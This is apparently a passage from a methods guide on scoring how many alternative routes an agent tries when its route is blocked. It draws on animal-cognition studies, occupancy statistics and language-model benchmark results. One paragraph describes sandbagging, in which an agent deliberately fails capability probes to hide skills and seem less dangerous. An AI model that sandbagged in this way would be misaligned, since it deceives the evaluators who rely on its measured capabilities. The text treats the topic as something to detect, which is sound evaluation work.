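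The experimenter has to set a mark for how reliable a route must be to count. A locksmith who can drill through half the locks she meets has good reason to try drilling when everything else has failed, but a strict mark would leave drilling out of her repertoire, so K wouldn't reflect her failure to try it. A low mark would add routes that hardly ever work to the denominator, and an agent that sensibly ignores them would appear to have made little effort. Since either choice is defensible, the experimenter can fix two marks in advance and report K for both.

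### Skills the probes miss

When a probe misses a skill, the denominator shrinks and the agent looks more driven than it is. If the probes find only four of the builder's eight routes, including the three he tries, his score rises from 0.38 to 0.75 with no change in his behavior.

Free trials reveal some of these errors. If an agent gets in by a route after failing the probe for it, the probe was probably wrong, and the experimenter can run it again with more repetitions. But free trials don't reveal a missed route that the agent never tries, and those are the routes that inflate the score.

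The wording of the probe is one common cause of misleading failures. In their first run on the ordinary-language puzzles, Hou and Tang meant to tell the models to fill in a row of houses from the first to the last, but a template error made the instruction name only the last house as the starting point. With this instruction, gpt-oss-20b gave the intended solution only about 1 percentage point more often than with no instruction. With the wording corrected, the increase was 54 points. Many of its answers to the faulty prompt fitted a search that began at the last house, so the model had apparently followed the instruction as written. Anyone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model couldn't follow a search order.

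The same run shows how a scoring program can hide a skill. Models that received a search order laid out their final answers differently, and the scoring program rejected many of these answers because of spelling or layout. As a result, a random search order seemed to cut Qwen3-1.7B's share of valid answers by 63 to 76 percentage points. With a better program, the change was less than 4 points. The researchers chose the better program after seeing the answers, which would be a reason for doubt, but they then repeated the experiment with the program fixed in advance and again found only small changes.

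A probe can also give the agent too little time or space to work. When Hou and Tang made models answer in 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) with no written reasoning, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. If an agent has an hour and unlimited notes in the free trials, the probes should allow the same. The tester also has to ask for the route itself. Asking models to choose at random among the valid solutions, in order to draw out the less common ones, barely changed how widely their answers were spread on the main puzzles.

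A language model told to pick a lock may refuse because it judges the request harmful, then pick the lock in a free trial where nobody has mentioned lock picking. An experimenter who records the refusal as a failure leaves a route the agent can execute out of the denominator. It's better to record refusals separately and compute the score with and without the refused routes. If an agent passes the probes for five routes, refuses two, fails one, and tries three of the five in the free trial, its score is 3/5 = 0.60 without the refused routes and 3/7 = 0.43 with them. Rewording the request, or testing a harmless version of the same task, may show which score is more accurate.

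The hardest case is an agent that fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More repetitions won't help, because the agent can fail every one of them. The pattern of failures may reveal sandbagging, such as when an agent can carry out each step of a route separately but never the whole, or fails simple versions as often as difficult ones. Training the agent on a few examples of success may also bring out a hidden skill, but it may instead teach a skill the agent lacked. An experimenter who can't rule out deliberate failure should report the score as a range, with the doubtful routes left out of the denominator at one end and included at the other. An agent that hides skills to seem less dangerous will also seem more determined on this score, and someone who doesn't know about the hidden skills will have trouble distinguishing it from an agent that really is more determined.

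### Probes that change later choices

Probing a route can make the agent aware of it. A tenant who has never thought of lifting the window out of its track will think of it once a probe tells her to do it, and she may get better at it with each repetition. She then has more routes to choose from in a later free trial.

Using a strategy can also make people choose it again, even if they learn nothing new. In *Strategy Repetition in Young and Older Adults*, Lemaire and Leclere asked young and older adults to estimate products such as 47 × 86 by rounding both numbers down or both up, whichever gave the better estimate. Both groups repeated the strategy they had just used more often than chance would predict. Schillemans (2012) connects such research to the Einstellung effect, in which people who have solved several problems by one method keep using it and overlook an easier one. People in the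 older studies had to discover the easier method, whereas people in the newer ones already know both. If the last probe before a free trial tested drilling, the locksmith may reach for the drill first just because of that probe.

Practice may have longer-lasting effects. Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten gave 147 sixth graders with below-average results in mathematics three fifteen-minute training sessions on division. One group had to write down its calculations and got help with a step-by-step plan. The other only practiced and was told whether each answer was right. By the final test, both groups chose to write out their calculations considerably more often, and the increase didn't differ between them. Practice with feedback may therefore be enough to change what pupils choose, even if nobody recommends a strategy. But the study had no untrained group, so the ordinary mathematics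 lessons the children had throughout may explain some of the change.

With many software agents, the experimenter can simply start every probe and every free trial in a new session with no memory of the others, making sure that nothing carries over through saved files or notes. People and animals can't be reset, so their free trials should come before the probes, as the choice condition came first in Fagginger Auer's study of division. The list of routes must still be complete before any trial begins.

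If the free trials come first, the subject may learn from them and pass probes that she would have failed earlier. With enough subjects, the experimenter can probe half of them before the free trials and half after. If the two halves try about the same number of routes, the subjects probably haven't learned much from the probes.

### Estimating routes that nobody has listed

Probes can only test routes that are on the list. Pilot runs help identify missing routes, as *Beyond Accuracy* found when it repeated its prompts, but the experimenter also needs some idea of how many are still missing.

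Statisticians have worked on this problem for other reasons. During the Second World War, the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Their estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

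The statistician Anne Chao later devised an estimate of the total number of kinds, which ecologists use to work out how many species live in an area. In its simplest form, this estimate, known as Chao1, is

S + f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of kinds seen so far, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. It gives a lower bound, so the true total may well be higher.

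Biologists have used such estimators to study the vocal repertoires of birds. A bird may sing its common songs hundreds of times in a morning and a rare one only once a week, so a recording of practical length will miss some. Biologists can treat each type of song as a species and estimate how many types they have not yet heard.

Suppose an experimenter asks an agent twenty times, in separate sessions, for one way into the house, and the answers contain six routes, which come up 9, 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. Two routes come up once each, so the estimated chance that the next answer will be a new route is 2/20, or 10 percent. Two come up twice each, so Chao1 gives 6 + 4/4 = 7 routes, which means at least one is probably missing. With so few answers, a small change in the counts can change the estimate a lot. If one of the routes that came up twice had come up once, and the most common route ten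 times, Chao1 would have given 6 + 9/2 = 10.5.

Both estimates assume that every observation is an independent draw with the same probabilities. Birds often violate this by repeating one song many times before switching. An agent that can see its earlier answers would violate it too, so the sessions need to be separate.

A more serious problem is that these methods estimate which routes an agent might still produce when left free, and it may be able to execute many more. If it gives the same route in all twenty answers, no route has come up exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new one is zero and the estimated total is one. Yet the agent may be able to carry out six routes when told to. Hou and Tang's models, for example, could usually produce solutions when told to that they rarely gave when left free. Even a route that an agent gives 4 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of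 being absent from twenty answers.

The estimate also doesn't identify the missing routes, so the experimenter can't probe them or check whether they are available in a given trial. The experimenter therefore shouldn't add the estimated number to K. If the estimate is well above the length of the list, the experimenter should look for more routes before the trials begin by asking the pilot agents further questions and consulting people who know the task.

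## Blocking routes and counting what the agent tries

Once the repertoire is established, the experimenter can run the free trials. If every route is open, a trial ends as soon as one works, so the number of routes the agent tries depends on how well its routes work.

Suppose a locksmith has four routes that each work 90 percent of the time, and a handyman has four that each work half the time. The pass mark is low enough to credit both with all four. Each stops once a route works, and would try every route once before giving up. On average the locksmith tries 1.1 routes and the handyman 1.9, and dividing by four gives scores of 0.28 and 0.47. The handyman's higher score makes him look more determined, although both are equally determined.

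Statisticians call this kind of problem censoring. A measurement is right-censored if observation ends too early, so that we know only that the true value is at least as high as the recorded one. If the locksmith gets in by her second route, she was willing to try at least two, and she might have tried four. *Behavioural type drives discovery and exploitation of a novel foraging task* measured how long wild squirrels took to reach three solutions of a puzzle box. It treated squirrels with fewer than three solutions as right-censored, since their times exceeded the observation period by an unknown amount.

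An unsolvable task keeps success from ending a trial. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an experimenter solved a tracing puzzle in front of each participant, then left them with many copies of an unsolvable one and a bell to ring when they wanted to stop. Each marked copy counted as one attempt. This count measures persistence well, but it doesn't measure how many routes someone tries, because every attempt is at the same puzzle. Someone who works out that the puzzle is impossible also has a good reason to stop.

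Another way is to give each route its own reward. *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality* used a box with 24 doors and four kinds of latch, so a raccoon that opened one door could go on to the others. But each new door gives the raccoon more food, so it may open a second one because it is hungry rather than to find another way to the same food.

Blocking each route as the agent masters or tries it suits the score best. Blocking after mastery works for animals, which remember what they learned in earlier trials. For a software agent, the experimenter can run a program that disables each available route when the agent first tries it, except the last one left. The outcome then stays reachable, and an agent that succeeds has tried every available route. If the experimenter instead chooses the open route in advance, the agent may try it first, and the count is censored again.

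Each block the agent runs into is one opportunity to switch, as long as the agent still has an available route it hasn't tried. With three available routes, the agent has at most two opportunities. Before the trials, the experimenter should repeat the probes with each block in place to check that the blocked route fails and the others still work. A block that accidentally disables a second route changes what the agent could have tried.

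### Kea and crows at a box with four openings

Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues (2011), in *Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use*, blocked routes one after another for two species of bird. Kea are mountain parrots from New Zealand that are not known to use tools in the wild. New Caledonian crows make and use stick tools. The researchers put food on a pole inside a transparent box, 23 centimetres on each side, with a different opening in each wall. A bird could get the food in four ways:

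- pull a string tied to the food
- pull open a window by its hook and reach inside
- drop a marble into a tube, so that it rolls down and knocks the food off the pole
- push a stick through a short tube and knock the food off with it

A session had up to ten trials, and each trial lasted until the bird got the food or ten minutes had passed. The researchers turned the box and rearranged its walls before every trial. They treated a route as mastered when a bird used only that route for two sessions in a row, used it correctly on nine trials in one session, or used it correctly on eight trials in a row. Then they blocked that route, for example by taking away the string or cementing the window shut, and continued with the others. Testing ended when a bird failed three trials in a row or had mastered all four routes.

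Six kea and four crows took part; a fifth crow never got used to the box. In the first session every kea touched all four devices and both kinds of tool, while the crows rarely touched anything but the string. All ten birds mastered the string first.

| Measure | Kea | Crows |
|---|---|---|
| Routes found in the first session, on average | 2.33 | 0.75 |
| Sessions from first mastered route to second | 1.3 on average (6 birds) | 2, 6 and 11 (3 birds) |
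| Sessions from second to third | 1.67 on average (6 birds) | 4 and 5 (2 birds) |
| Sessions from third to fourth | 5 (1 bird) | 4 (1 bird) |

(The article's text gives 4 sessions and the table gives 6, but the sessions the article lists for that crow imply 6.) One kea, Kermit, and one crow, Uék, mastered all four routes, so both species are capable of it.

The switching times probably understate the difference between the species. Boycott, a crow that mastered only the string, was the slowest of all, but he has no switching time and so is left out of the crows' figures. His time is right-censored, like those of the squirrels that hadn't solved their box three times. With so few birds, leaving out one can change the figures a great deal.

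These times also include both how long a bird takes to leave the old route and how long it takes to master the new one. McCune, Blaisdell and colleagues (2023), in *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts*, separated the two in great-tailed grackles. When an opening that a grackle had solved stopped working, they measured how long the bird took to attempt a different one, whether or not it succeeded. They also recorded how many trials the bird took to solve each opening. The time to attempt a different opening is the better measure for a score of routes tried, because it depends less on skill.

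Researchers also have to decide how much practice to allow before each block. Kea and crows had to use a route many times before it was blocked, which may have made it a habit. In *The effects of social and foraging experiences across cognitive domains*, the researchers put wasps in a small box with three kinds of escape door and taped a door shut after a wasp had left by it three times. Requiring only a few uses gives habits less time to form, but an animal can more easily meet that requirement by luck.

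### Attempts outside the repertoire

After the other openings were closed, all six kea carried a stick to the right opening and touched the box with it. A kea's curved beak holds a stick badly, and only Kermit learned to get the food that way, by steadying the stick with his foot while he moved his beak to the far end. The other five birds had therefore tried four routes but could execute only three. Dividing the routes tried by the routes they could execute would give an impossible score of 4/3 = 1.33.

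The experimenter should count only routes in the repertoire toward the ratio and report the rest separately. Each of the five kea then scores 3/3 = 1.00 and has one attempt outside the repertoire. The extra attempts are worth reporting because a bird that tries something it can't do is clearly still pursuing the food. But including them in the numerator would favor clumsy agents, since an agent that fails more probes has more routes outside its repertoire to try.

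Some attempts used routes that nobody had planned. A kea called Luke broke the top of the box while trying to force it open, and most of the kea tried to turn the box over, so the researchers had to fix it to the floor. Under the rule for unlisted routes, if overturning the box could have produced the food, the experimenter would add it to the list and probe every bird on that route.

The study has no probes separate from the trials that measure switching, so it can't supply a repertoire for this score. Taking the repertoire from those trials would be circular, and Boycott's 1/1 would equal Kermit's 4/4. The study comes closer to a probe for the stick. When a bird had only one tool opening left and failed three times, the researchers removed the tool for the route it had already mastered and gave it three more trials. Five kea still failed, which is fairly good evidence that they couldn't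 use the stick.

Mastery in such trials also depends partly on drive. *Innovation, Inhibition and Flexibility in Rhesus Macaques* reports that the time an animal spends actively working is perhaps the most common predictor of success at these boxes across species. If the repertoire were counted from the same trials, more driven animals would therefore have larger denominators, which could cancel the difference the experimenter wants to measure. Auersperg and colleagues did not claim to measure drive, and wrote that proving goal-directedness would require tests they hadn't run.

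### What counts as trying a route

Every kea would have tried all four routes in the first session if touching a device counted as trying a route, but they would have tried only 2.33 on average if success were required. The study's own scoring wouldn't settle which definition to use, because a trial was correct only if the bird got the food without first trying another way. That rule makes sense as a test of mastery, but a count of routes tried needs to include the failed attempts it sets aside.

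For each route, the experimenter can write down the first action that is part of carrying it out, not just looking around. This might be putting a tool into the keyhole for picking a lock, or bringing a stick to the right opening for the stick route. For a software agent, reading a tool's instructions wouldn't count, but calling the tool with real data would.

*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) has a similar rule for responses to a failure. A response counts as recovery if the agent itself retries or adopts an alternative that still moves the task forward. Waiting, logging the problem, reassuring someone or passing the work to a person does not count. For an agent registering hospital patients, proposing to take a patient's name verbally and store the data locally counted as recovery, but proposing to apologize to the patient for the long wait did not. Because the rule counts both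 retries and alternatives, the experimenter has to record them separately for the route score.

Animal researchers already keep some of these records. Huebner and Fichtel (2015), in *Innovation and behavioral flexibility in wild redfronted lemurs*, gave lemurs a box whose lid opened differently in each task, and counted how often each lemur used the old technique after it had stopped working. They also report that three chimpanzees in an earlier study never gave up a technique that had become useless. *Are generalists more innovative than specialists?*, a study of mouse lemurs, measured "change latency", the time an animal needed to abandon a technique that had worked before. Both measures describe how long an agent stays with a blocked route, and belong in the record next to the number of new routes.

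Huebner and Fichtel's other measure, the number of different behaviors a lemur showed, is less useful here because it included touching the box and handling parts that did nothing. A lemur could show five behaviors in the last task, although only one technique opened the box.

### Which routes are available

A route in the repertoire belongs to the available set only if it is also present, permitted and within the agent's resources, and each of these conditions can be hard to apply.

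A blocked route belongs in the available set only if the agent could not have known it was blocked without trying it. If glue is hidden inside the keyhole, the locksmith can find it only by trying the lock, so picking stays in the set and counts as tried when she attempts it. If a sign on the door says the keyhole is full of glue, she would be foolish to try picking the lock, and the experimenter should leave picking out of the set. Otherwise an agent that read the sign would lose points for acting on it.

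The experimenter also needs a written rule for which routes are permitted. If the lease forbids drilling, drilling doesn't count as an available route, even if the locksmith drills anyway. The experimenter records it separately, as with other forbidden shortcuts taken when the official path is blocked. Such shortcuts raise their own questions about motivation.

Resources are harder to handle because each attempt uses some of them up. Suppose a trial lasts 60 minutes, and the probes showed that the locksmith needs 10 minutes to pick the lock, 5 to slip the latch, 15 to lift out the window and 40 to drill. Each route fits within the hour, but all four together take 70 minutes. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, she will have 30 minutes left after trying the first three, which isn't enough to drill. Keeping drilling in the set would lower her score from 3/3 to 3/4 for not trying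 a route she no longer had time to complete.

The simplest solution is to give the agent a large enough budget to try every route in sequence. If that would make the trial too long, the experimenter has to update the set of executable routes after each block. *CostBench* (2025), a test of planning with tools, does something similar. Its blocks can remove tools or change their costs, so a program recalculates the length of the best remaining path after each block and uses it to time the next one. The test also limits the number of blocks so that the goal stays reachable.

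### Blocks the agent has not understood

An agent may fail to switch routes because it doesn't know that its route is blocked, or because it knows something is wrong but not what. *When Successful Strategies Fail* provides the most detailed evidence of this for language models. It uses a pipeline called AGNI, which takes a computer task that GPT-5.5 has solved and changes something the solution relied on, for example by making the folder where the model had saved its results read-only. The instruction and the grading stay the same. The researchers kept a changed task only if the old solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 solved the task in at least one new run.

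Each task has three versions. The base version is unchanged. In the changed version, the agent has to discover the change. In the disclosed version, the instruction describes the change but doesn't say what to do about it. Seven models attempted each base and changed task five times, with at most 32 turns per run. On the first of three sets of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1 percent on the base tasks to 53.4 percent on the changed ones. It fell from 63.6 to 37.6 percent on the second set and from 56.2 to 39.8 percent on the third.

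The table shows the results for the first set. The last three columns describe runs on the changed tasks.

| Model | Base success | Changed success | Runs with a retry | Retries followed by another retry | Runs that stopped right after a failed or partial step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% | 9% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 50% | 20% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% | 6% | 11% |
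| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 40% | 21% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% | 45% | 16% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 35% | 31% |

GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the base tasks and much worse on the changed ones. Both retried in a similar share of runs, but GPT-5.4-mini was far more likely to retry again on its next step. GPT-5.5's figures probably make it look better than it is, because the researchers discarded changed tasks that it couldn't solve.

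Telling the models about the change recovered 71.7 percent of the lost success on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 percent for individual models. Much of the loss therefore came from the difficulty of discovering and understanding the change. The rest has at least two possible explanations, which are that a model knows about the change but doesn't look for another route, or that it looks for one but can't carry it out. The researchers had shown only that GPT-5.5 could solve the changed tasks, so Mistral-Large-3 may have failed some of them because it couldn't execute the alternative route. Testing which routes each model can execute would help to separate these explanations.

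The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized that something was unexpected in about the same share of runs, 80.6 and 80.0 percent. But GPT-5.5 correctly identified the change in 78.5 percent of runs, and Grok in only 55.3 percent. They got past the obstacle in 77.5 and 47.1 percent. Most of the difference between the models appeared when they had to diagnose the change. An observer who counted Grok's routes without checking whether it had identified the change could have attributed its failures to switch routes to weak drive.

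Some agents never run into the block. In one task, a model had to build a login service, and a changed setting made the finished program crash when it started. One run by GPT-5.5 launched the program, saw the error and fixed it. Another checked that the program's file existed and stopped. The second run should not count as giving up. As far as the agent could tell, its route had worked, so it had no opportunity to switch.

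A model may see evidence of a problem and still fail to act on it. In another task, a model had to restore a biography that mentioned Stanford, but the version-control program Git had been set to reuse an old decision and keep the previous text. Kimi-2.6 noticed in two runs that the old text was still there. In one run it recovered the new text, and in the other it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved.

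Decoys can make blocks even harder to notice. When *PlanBench-XL* blocks a tool, it can replace it with decoy tools that look usable. *PlanBench-XL* recorded whether the agent ignored a decoy's output, used it only to search for further tools, or passed the returned value to a later tool. An agent that passes the value on is probably still relying on a route that no longer works.

The experimenter can test for this problem by running each blocked trial in a hidden and a disclosed version. The available set for the disclosed version excludes the route the agent has been told is blocked. If an agent tries one further route when the block is hidden and three when it's disclosed, poor diagnosis explains much of its low count in the hidden version. If it stops early in both versions, poor diagnosis is a less likely explanation, though the agent may still be unable to think of another route. *Hell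 or High Water* (2025) tested agents that had to search more than four thousand functions for useful ones, some of which suddenly became unavailable. The agents often failed to try another approach even when the researchers narrowed the search, so the number of functions was not the only obstacle.

The experimenter should count attempted routes directly, because the labels in *When Successful Strategies Fail* can't replace that count. A run reached the "revised" stage only if a changed strategy got past the obstacle, so an agent that tried three other routes without success would not have reached it.

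It's also better not to ask agents to label their own actions during the trial, because labeling can change their performance. When the researchers told a trained version of Qwen3-8B to mark each command as, for example, diagnosing or revising, its success on the changed tasks rose from 29.5 to 32.6 percent. The reasoning setting, like time and notes, has to be the same in the probes and the free trials, since GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 percent of the changed tasks at its lowest setting and 61.9 percent at its highest.

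### Running out of time and giving up

Two agents can try the same number of routes for different reasons. Suppose two locksmiths each have four routes and an hour to try them. One is still working on her second route when the hour runs out. The other tries two and goes home after twenty minutes. Both score 2/4, but only the first locksmith's count is right-censored, because she might have tried three or four routes with more time, whereas the second stopped by choice.

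In *RoboARC*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined how runs end when AI coding agents control simulated robots. The test has 90 physical puzzles, such as separating two interlocked metal pieces. In one version, the agents can read the exact state of the simulation and reset it as often as they like. In the other, they have only camera images and similar sensor readings, and get a single attempt. Sessions usually lasted up to about three hours.

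Of 2,214 failed runs by seven agents, 40.4 percent used up their budget. The researchers read a sample of transcripts to estimate how the others ended. The agent gave up in about 39 percent of the failed runs, usually saying that time was running out (28.5 percent of all failed runs). In most of the remaining cases where it gave up, it said it had no new approach or judged the task impossible. The options an agent lists after the trial can help show whether it had simply failed to think of a route.

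An agent that says it is stopping for lack of time may or may not be right. Claude Opus 5.5 abandoned a lock-picking task with about 28 minutes left, saying it was short of time. In about 15 percent of the runs where the agent gave this reason, it had more than an hour left. Even an hour may be too little to start again, since half of the solved runs took longer than 65 minutes in the version with full access and longer than 77 minutes in the other.

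The experimenter can use the probes to check such claims. If the time left is less than the agent needed in the probes for its quickest untried route, the experimenter should treat the run as censored, because the agent couldn't have finished another route. If there was enough time, the stop was voluntary. For example, a locksmith who leaves with 25 minutes left, when the window would take her 15, has given up, even if she says she ran out of time.

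An agent that uses up its budget isn't necessarily more determined or more flexible than one that gives up. Wang and colleagues called a run stuck if the step it failed on had taken at least a third of the run's time and three or more failed attempts. By that definition, 49.5 percent of the runs that exhausted their budget were stuck, as were 48.2 percent of those that gave up for lack of time. The researchers also noted that some agents changed only a step size, a force or a threshold after a miss. Under the route rule these are retries, so a run can contain dozens of attempts and only one route.

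Some runs end because an attempt ruins the task. In 140 of the failed runs, the agent met a failure condition, which in these puzzles could be dropping a part. Such a failure may close off a route the agent would have tried next. These endings differ from timeouts and decisions to stop, and the record should list the routes they removed. Runs that end in a technical fault should be repeated.

Experiments with people and animals have the same problem. In *Can Habits Impede Creativity by Inducing Fixation?*, participants had five minutes to assemble each of two wooden puzzles, and those who gave up received the same score as those who ran out of time. This would distort a measure of persistence, though it matters little for a measure of success. *The role of domestication and experience in 'looking back' towards humans*, a study of dogs and wolves, extended an unsolvable trial from the usual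 one or two minutes to three, to give the more persistent animals time to stop trying and look at a person. In the tracing experiment, only three participants were still working at the 30-minute limit, so nearly everyone chose when to stop.

### A record for each trial

The record has two parts, and the first describes the trial as a whole. In the example below, the list has five routes, and the locksmith failed the probe for the fifth, which was to force the garage door.

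| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent, settings and tools | Locksmith, with her own tools |
| Outcome and list of routes | Inside the house; list of five routes |
| Repertoire, with time needed for each route | Pick (10 min), latch (5), window (15), drill (40); K = 4 |
| Routes left out, with reasons | Drill: forbidden by the lease |
| Available set at the start | Pick, latch, window |
| Budget, and whether the agent knows it | 60 minutes; known |
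| Blocks, and whether disclosed | Each route blocked when first tried, except the last; hidden |
| Ending and time left | Stopped by choice; 25 minutes left |
| Reason the agent gave | "Nothing else will work" |
| Attempts outside the repertoire | Garage door, once |
| Forbidden or unlisted routes tried | None |

The second part has one row for each opportunity to switch.

| Field | First opportunity | Second opportunity |
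|---|---|---|
| Blocked route | Pick | Latch |
| Evidence that the agent noticed the block | Said that the pick wouldn't go in | Pushed on the door and felt it hold |
| Evidence that it identified the cause | Found glue in the keyhole | None |
| Retries of the blocked route | 2 | 1 |
| Time until it left the blocked route | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Available routes not yet tried | Latch, window | Window |
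| Next available route tried | Latch | None |

She tried two of the three available routes and one outside her repertoire, then stopped with enough time left to lift out the window. The second row of evidence matters because she never worked out that someone had thrown the deadbolt. If she had, she might have realized that the window didn't depend on it. A disclosed trial, in which she is told about the deadbolt, would test this.

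## Computing the score

The locksmith in the sample record tried two of her three available routes, so her tried-to-available ratio is 2/3 = 0.67. The ratio is T/K, where T is the number of distinct available routes an agent tried and K is the number of routes in its repertoire. In the examples below, every route in the repertoire is available, so K is also the number of available routes. Where some routes are missing or forbidden, the number of available routes replaces K in every formula.

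The ratio is undefined when K is 0. An agent with no routes hasn't neglected any, so the experimenter should leave its score blank instead of entering a zero. Hou and Tang do the same when a model gives no valid answer to a puzzle, because they can't calculate how varied its answers are without any valid ones.

When K is 1, any agent that makes an attempt scores 1.00, whether or not it would have switched after a failure. Larger repertoires have a milder form of this problem. An agent that starts at all scores at least 1/K, which is 0.50 with two routes and 0.08 with twelve. Leaving out the first route removes this head start:

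(T − 1)/(K − 1)

This version counts only switches. The locksmith made one of two possible switches, so she scores 0.50. An agent that never switches scores 0, and one that tries every route scores 1. With only one route, the formula is undefined, as it should be, because the agent had nothing to switch to. If an agent never starts, the formula gives a meaningless negative number, so the experimenter should instead record that no attempt took place.

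Both versions of the score can take only a few values when K is small. With two routes, the second version can only be 0 or 1, and with three it can also be 0.50. A single trial then provides very little information, so the experimenter needs to average the scores from many trials.

### A fixed number of attempts

Suppose two software agents, A and B, each have to recover a lost file. A can execute 12 routes. B can execute four: restoring the file from the trash, a backup, an email attachment or an earlier version. Each agent gets six attempts, and every route fails. A tries six different routes. B tries all four of its routes, then retries two of them.

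A has the higher raw count, 6 to 4, but B has the higher ratio T/K, 1.00 to 0.50. Leaving out the first route widens the gap in the ratio slightly, to 1.00 against 0.45. B had tried all its routes and A had used all its attempts, so neither could have tried more routes, and 0.50 was the highest T/K A could get.

One fix is to divide T by the most routes the agent could have tried, which is min(K, b), the smaller of K and the number of attempts b. This maximum is 6 for A and 4 for B, so both agents now score 1. But an agent can also score high by luck, and luck raises the score more with some repertoires than with others.

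### What a random chooser would try

If an agent picks one of its K routes at random on every attempt, ignoring what has already failed, then working out how many different routes it tries is the classical occupancy problem. *A Markovian Perspective on the Classical Occupancy Problem* (Van Mechelen, 2020) traces the problem to Abraham de Moivre, who asked in 1711 how many different faces would appear in a given number of throws of a die.

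On any one attempt, the random chooser misses a given route with probability 1 − 1/K. It misses that route on all b attempts with probability (1 − 1/K)^b. Since there are K routes, it leaves out K(1 − 1/K)^b of them on average, and the expected number it tries is

R = K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^b).

Six throws of an ordinary die therefore show about four different faces. For B, R is 4 × (1 − 0.75⁶) = 3.29, and for A it is 12 × (1 − (11/12)⁶) = 4.88. Dividing by K gives the random chooser a score of 0.82 with B's repertoire and 0.41 with A's. Random choice scores twice as high with the smaller repertoire, so the plain ratio penalizes agents with more skills when the number of attempts is fixed.

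Dividing by min(K, b) instead does not give the random chooser the same score for every repertoire size. Its scores of about 0.81 with A's repertoire and 0.82 with B's are close only because of the numbers in this example. With six attempts, it would score 0.98 with a repertoire of two routes and 0.67 with a repertoire of six.

The experimenter can avoid most of the problem by giving each agent as many attempts as it has routes. A random chooser then has a T/K of 0.68 with four routes, 0.65 with twelve and 0.64 with 48. Experiments on rats' spatial memory likewise often give the rat as many choices as the maze has arms. But an agent with more routes then has a longer trial, in which it may get tired or run out of money.

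### Subtracting the random baseline

If the number of attempts has to be the same for everyone, the experimenter can measure how far the agent got from random choice toward the most it could have tried:

corrected score = (T − R)/(min(K, b) − R)

A random chooser scores 0 on average, and an agent that tries as many routes as possible scores 1. The score has the same algebraic form as Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. The table adds a third agent, C, which has the same four routes and six attempts as B but never tries the earlier version.

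| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes the agent can execute, K | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Distinct routes tried, T | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| T/K | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| (T − 1)/(K − 1) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Routes a random chooser would try, R | 4.88 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Corrected score | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

C looks more thorough than A on the first two ratios but far worse on the corrected score. Its negative score is less serious than it looks, because C tried three different routes, which is also the most likely result of choosing at random. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of six choices from four routes, 2,160 contain exactly three different routes. The score falls below zero only because the random average is 3.29 and the number of routes tried must be a whole number.

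Perfect scores are just as fragile in a single trial. A random chooser would try all four of B's routes 38 percent of the time, and six different routes out of A's twelve 22 percent of the time. Van Mechelen also gives the variance of the random chooser's count:

K(1 − 1/K)^b + K(K − 1)(1 − 2/K)^b − K²(1 − 1/K)^(2b)

For B's repertoire the variance is 0.39, so the standard deviation is 0.63 routes. Dividing by min(K, b) − R, which is 0.71, gives 0.88 on the scale of the corrected score. Averaging over 20 trials reduces this to 0.20, and over 100 trials to 0.09.

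The correction works badly when K and b are far apart, because a random chooser comes close to the maximum and the denominator is close to zero. With six attempts and two routes, R is 1.97, and an agent that sticks to one route scores −31. If there are 100 routes instead, an agent that tries five of them scores −5.8. The experimenter should choose a number of attempts close to the typical K. For example, C would have scored 0.21 if it had tried three of its four routes in four attempts.

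The score also doesn't distinguish stopping early from repeating routes. C scores −0.40 whether it tried three routes once each and stopped, or used all six attempts and repeated itself three times. Recalculating the score with the number of attempts the agent used separates the two cases. If C stopped after three attempts, R is 2.31 and the most routes it could have tried is 3, so it scores 1.00. If it used all six, its score stays at −0.40.

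Retrying a route after one failure may be sensible if the route works only four times in five. The corrected score therefore suits trials in which a blocked route stays blocked and the agent can tell.

### Other versions of chance

The experimenter has to decide what sort of thoughtless agent to use as the baseline. Few agents would choose a route at random immediately after seeing it fail. One that avoids repeating its last choice but otherwise picks at random would try, on average,

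K − (K − 1)(1 − 1/(K − 1))^(b − 1)

routes. This is 3.60 for B and 5.17 for A, so it is a harder baseline to beat, and C's score falls to −1.53. A and B still score 1, because no baseline can lower the score of an agent that reached the maximum. The report should state which baseline it uses, and the experimenter should choose it before the trials.

An agent that strongly favors one route can score below zero even if it uses every attempt. Suppose an agent with B's repertoire picks the backup 70 percent of the time and each of the other three routes 10 percent of the time, regardless of what has failed. Over six attempts, it will try the backup at least once with probability 1 − 0.3⁶ and each of the others with probability 1 − 0.9⁶, so it tries 2.40 different routes on average. Its average corrected score is −1.24. The models in Hou and Tang's puzzles had favorites of about this strength,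 so a negative score may only mean that an agent favors one route.

Technical faults also lower the number of routes an agent can try. If the connection drops on a fifth of all attempts, those attempts never reach the route the agent chose. Van Mechelen covers this case with balls thrown at a row of urns, where each ball stays in its urn with probability p and otherwise falls through. The baseline becomes

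R = K(1 − (1 − p/K)^b).

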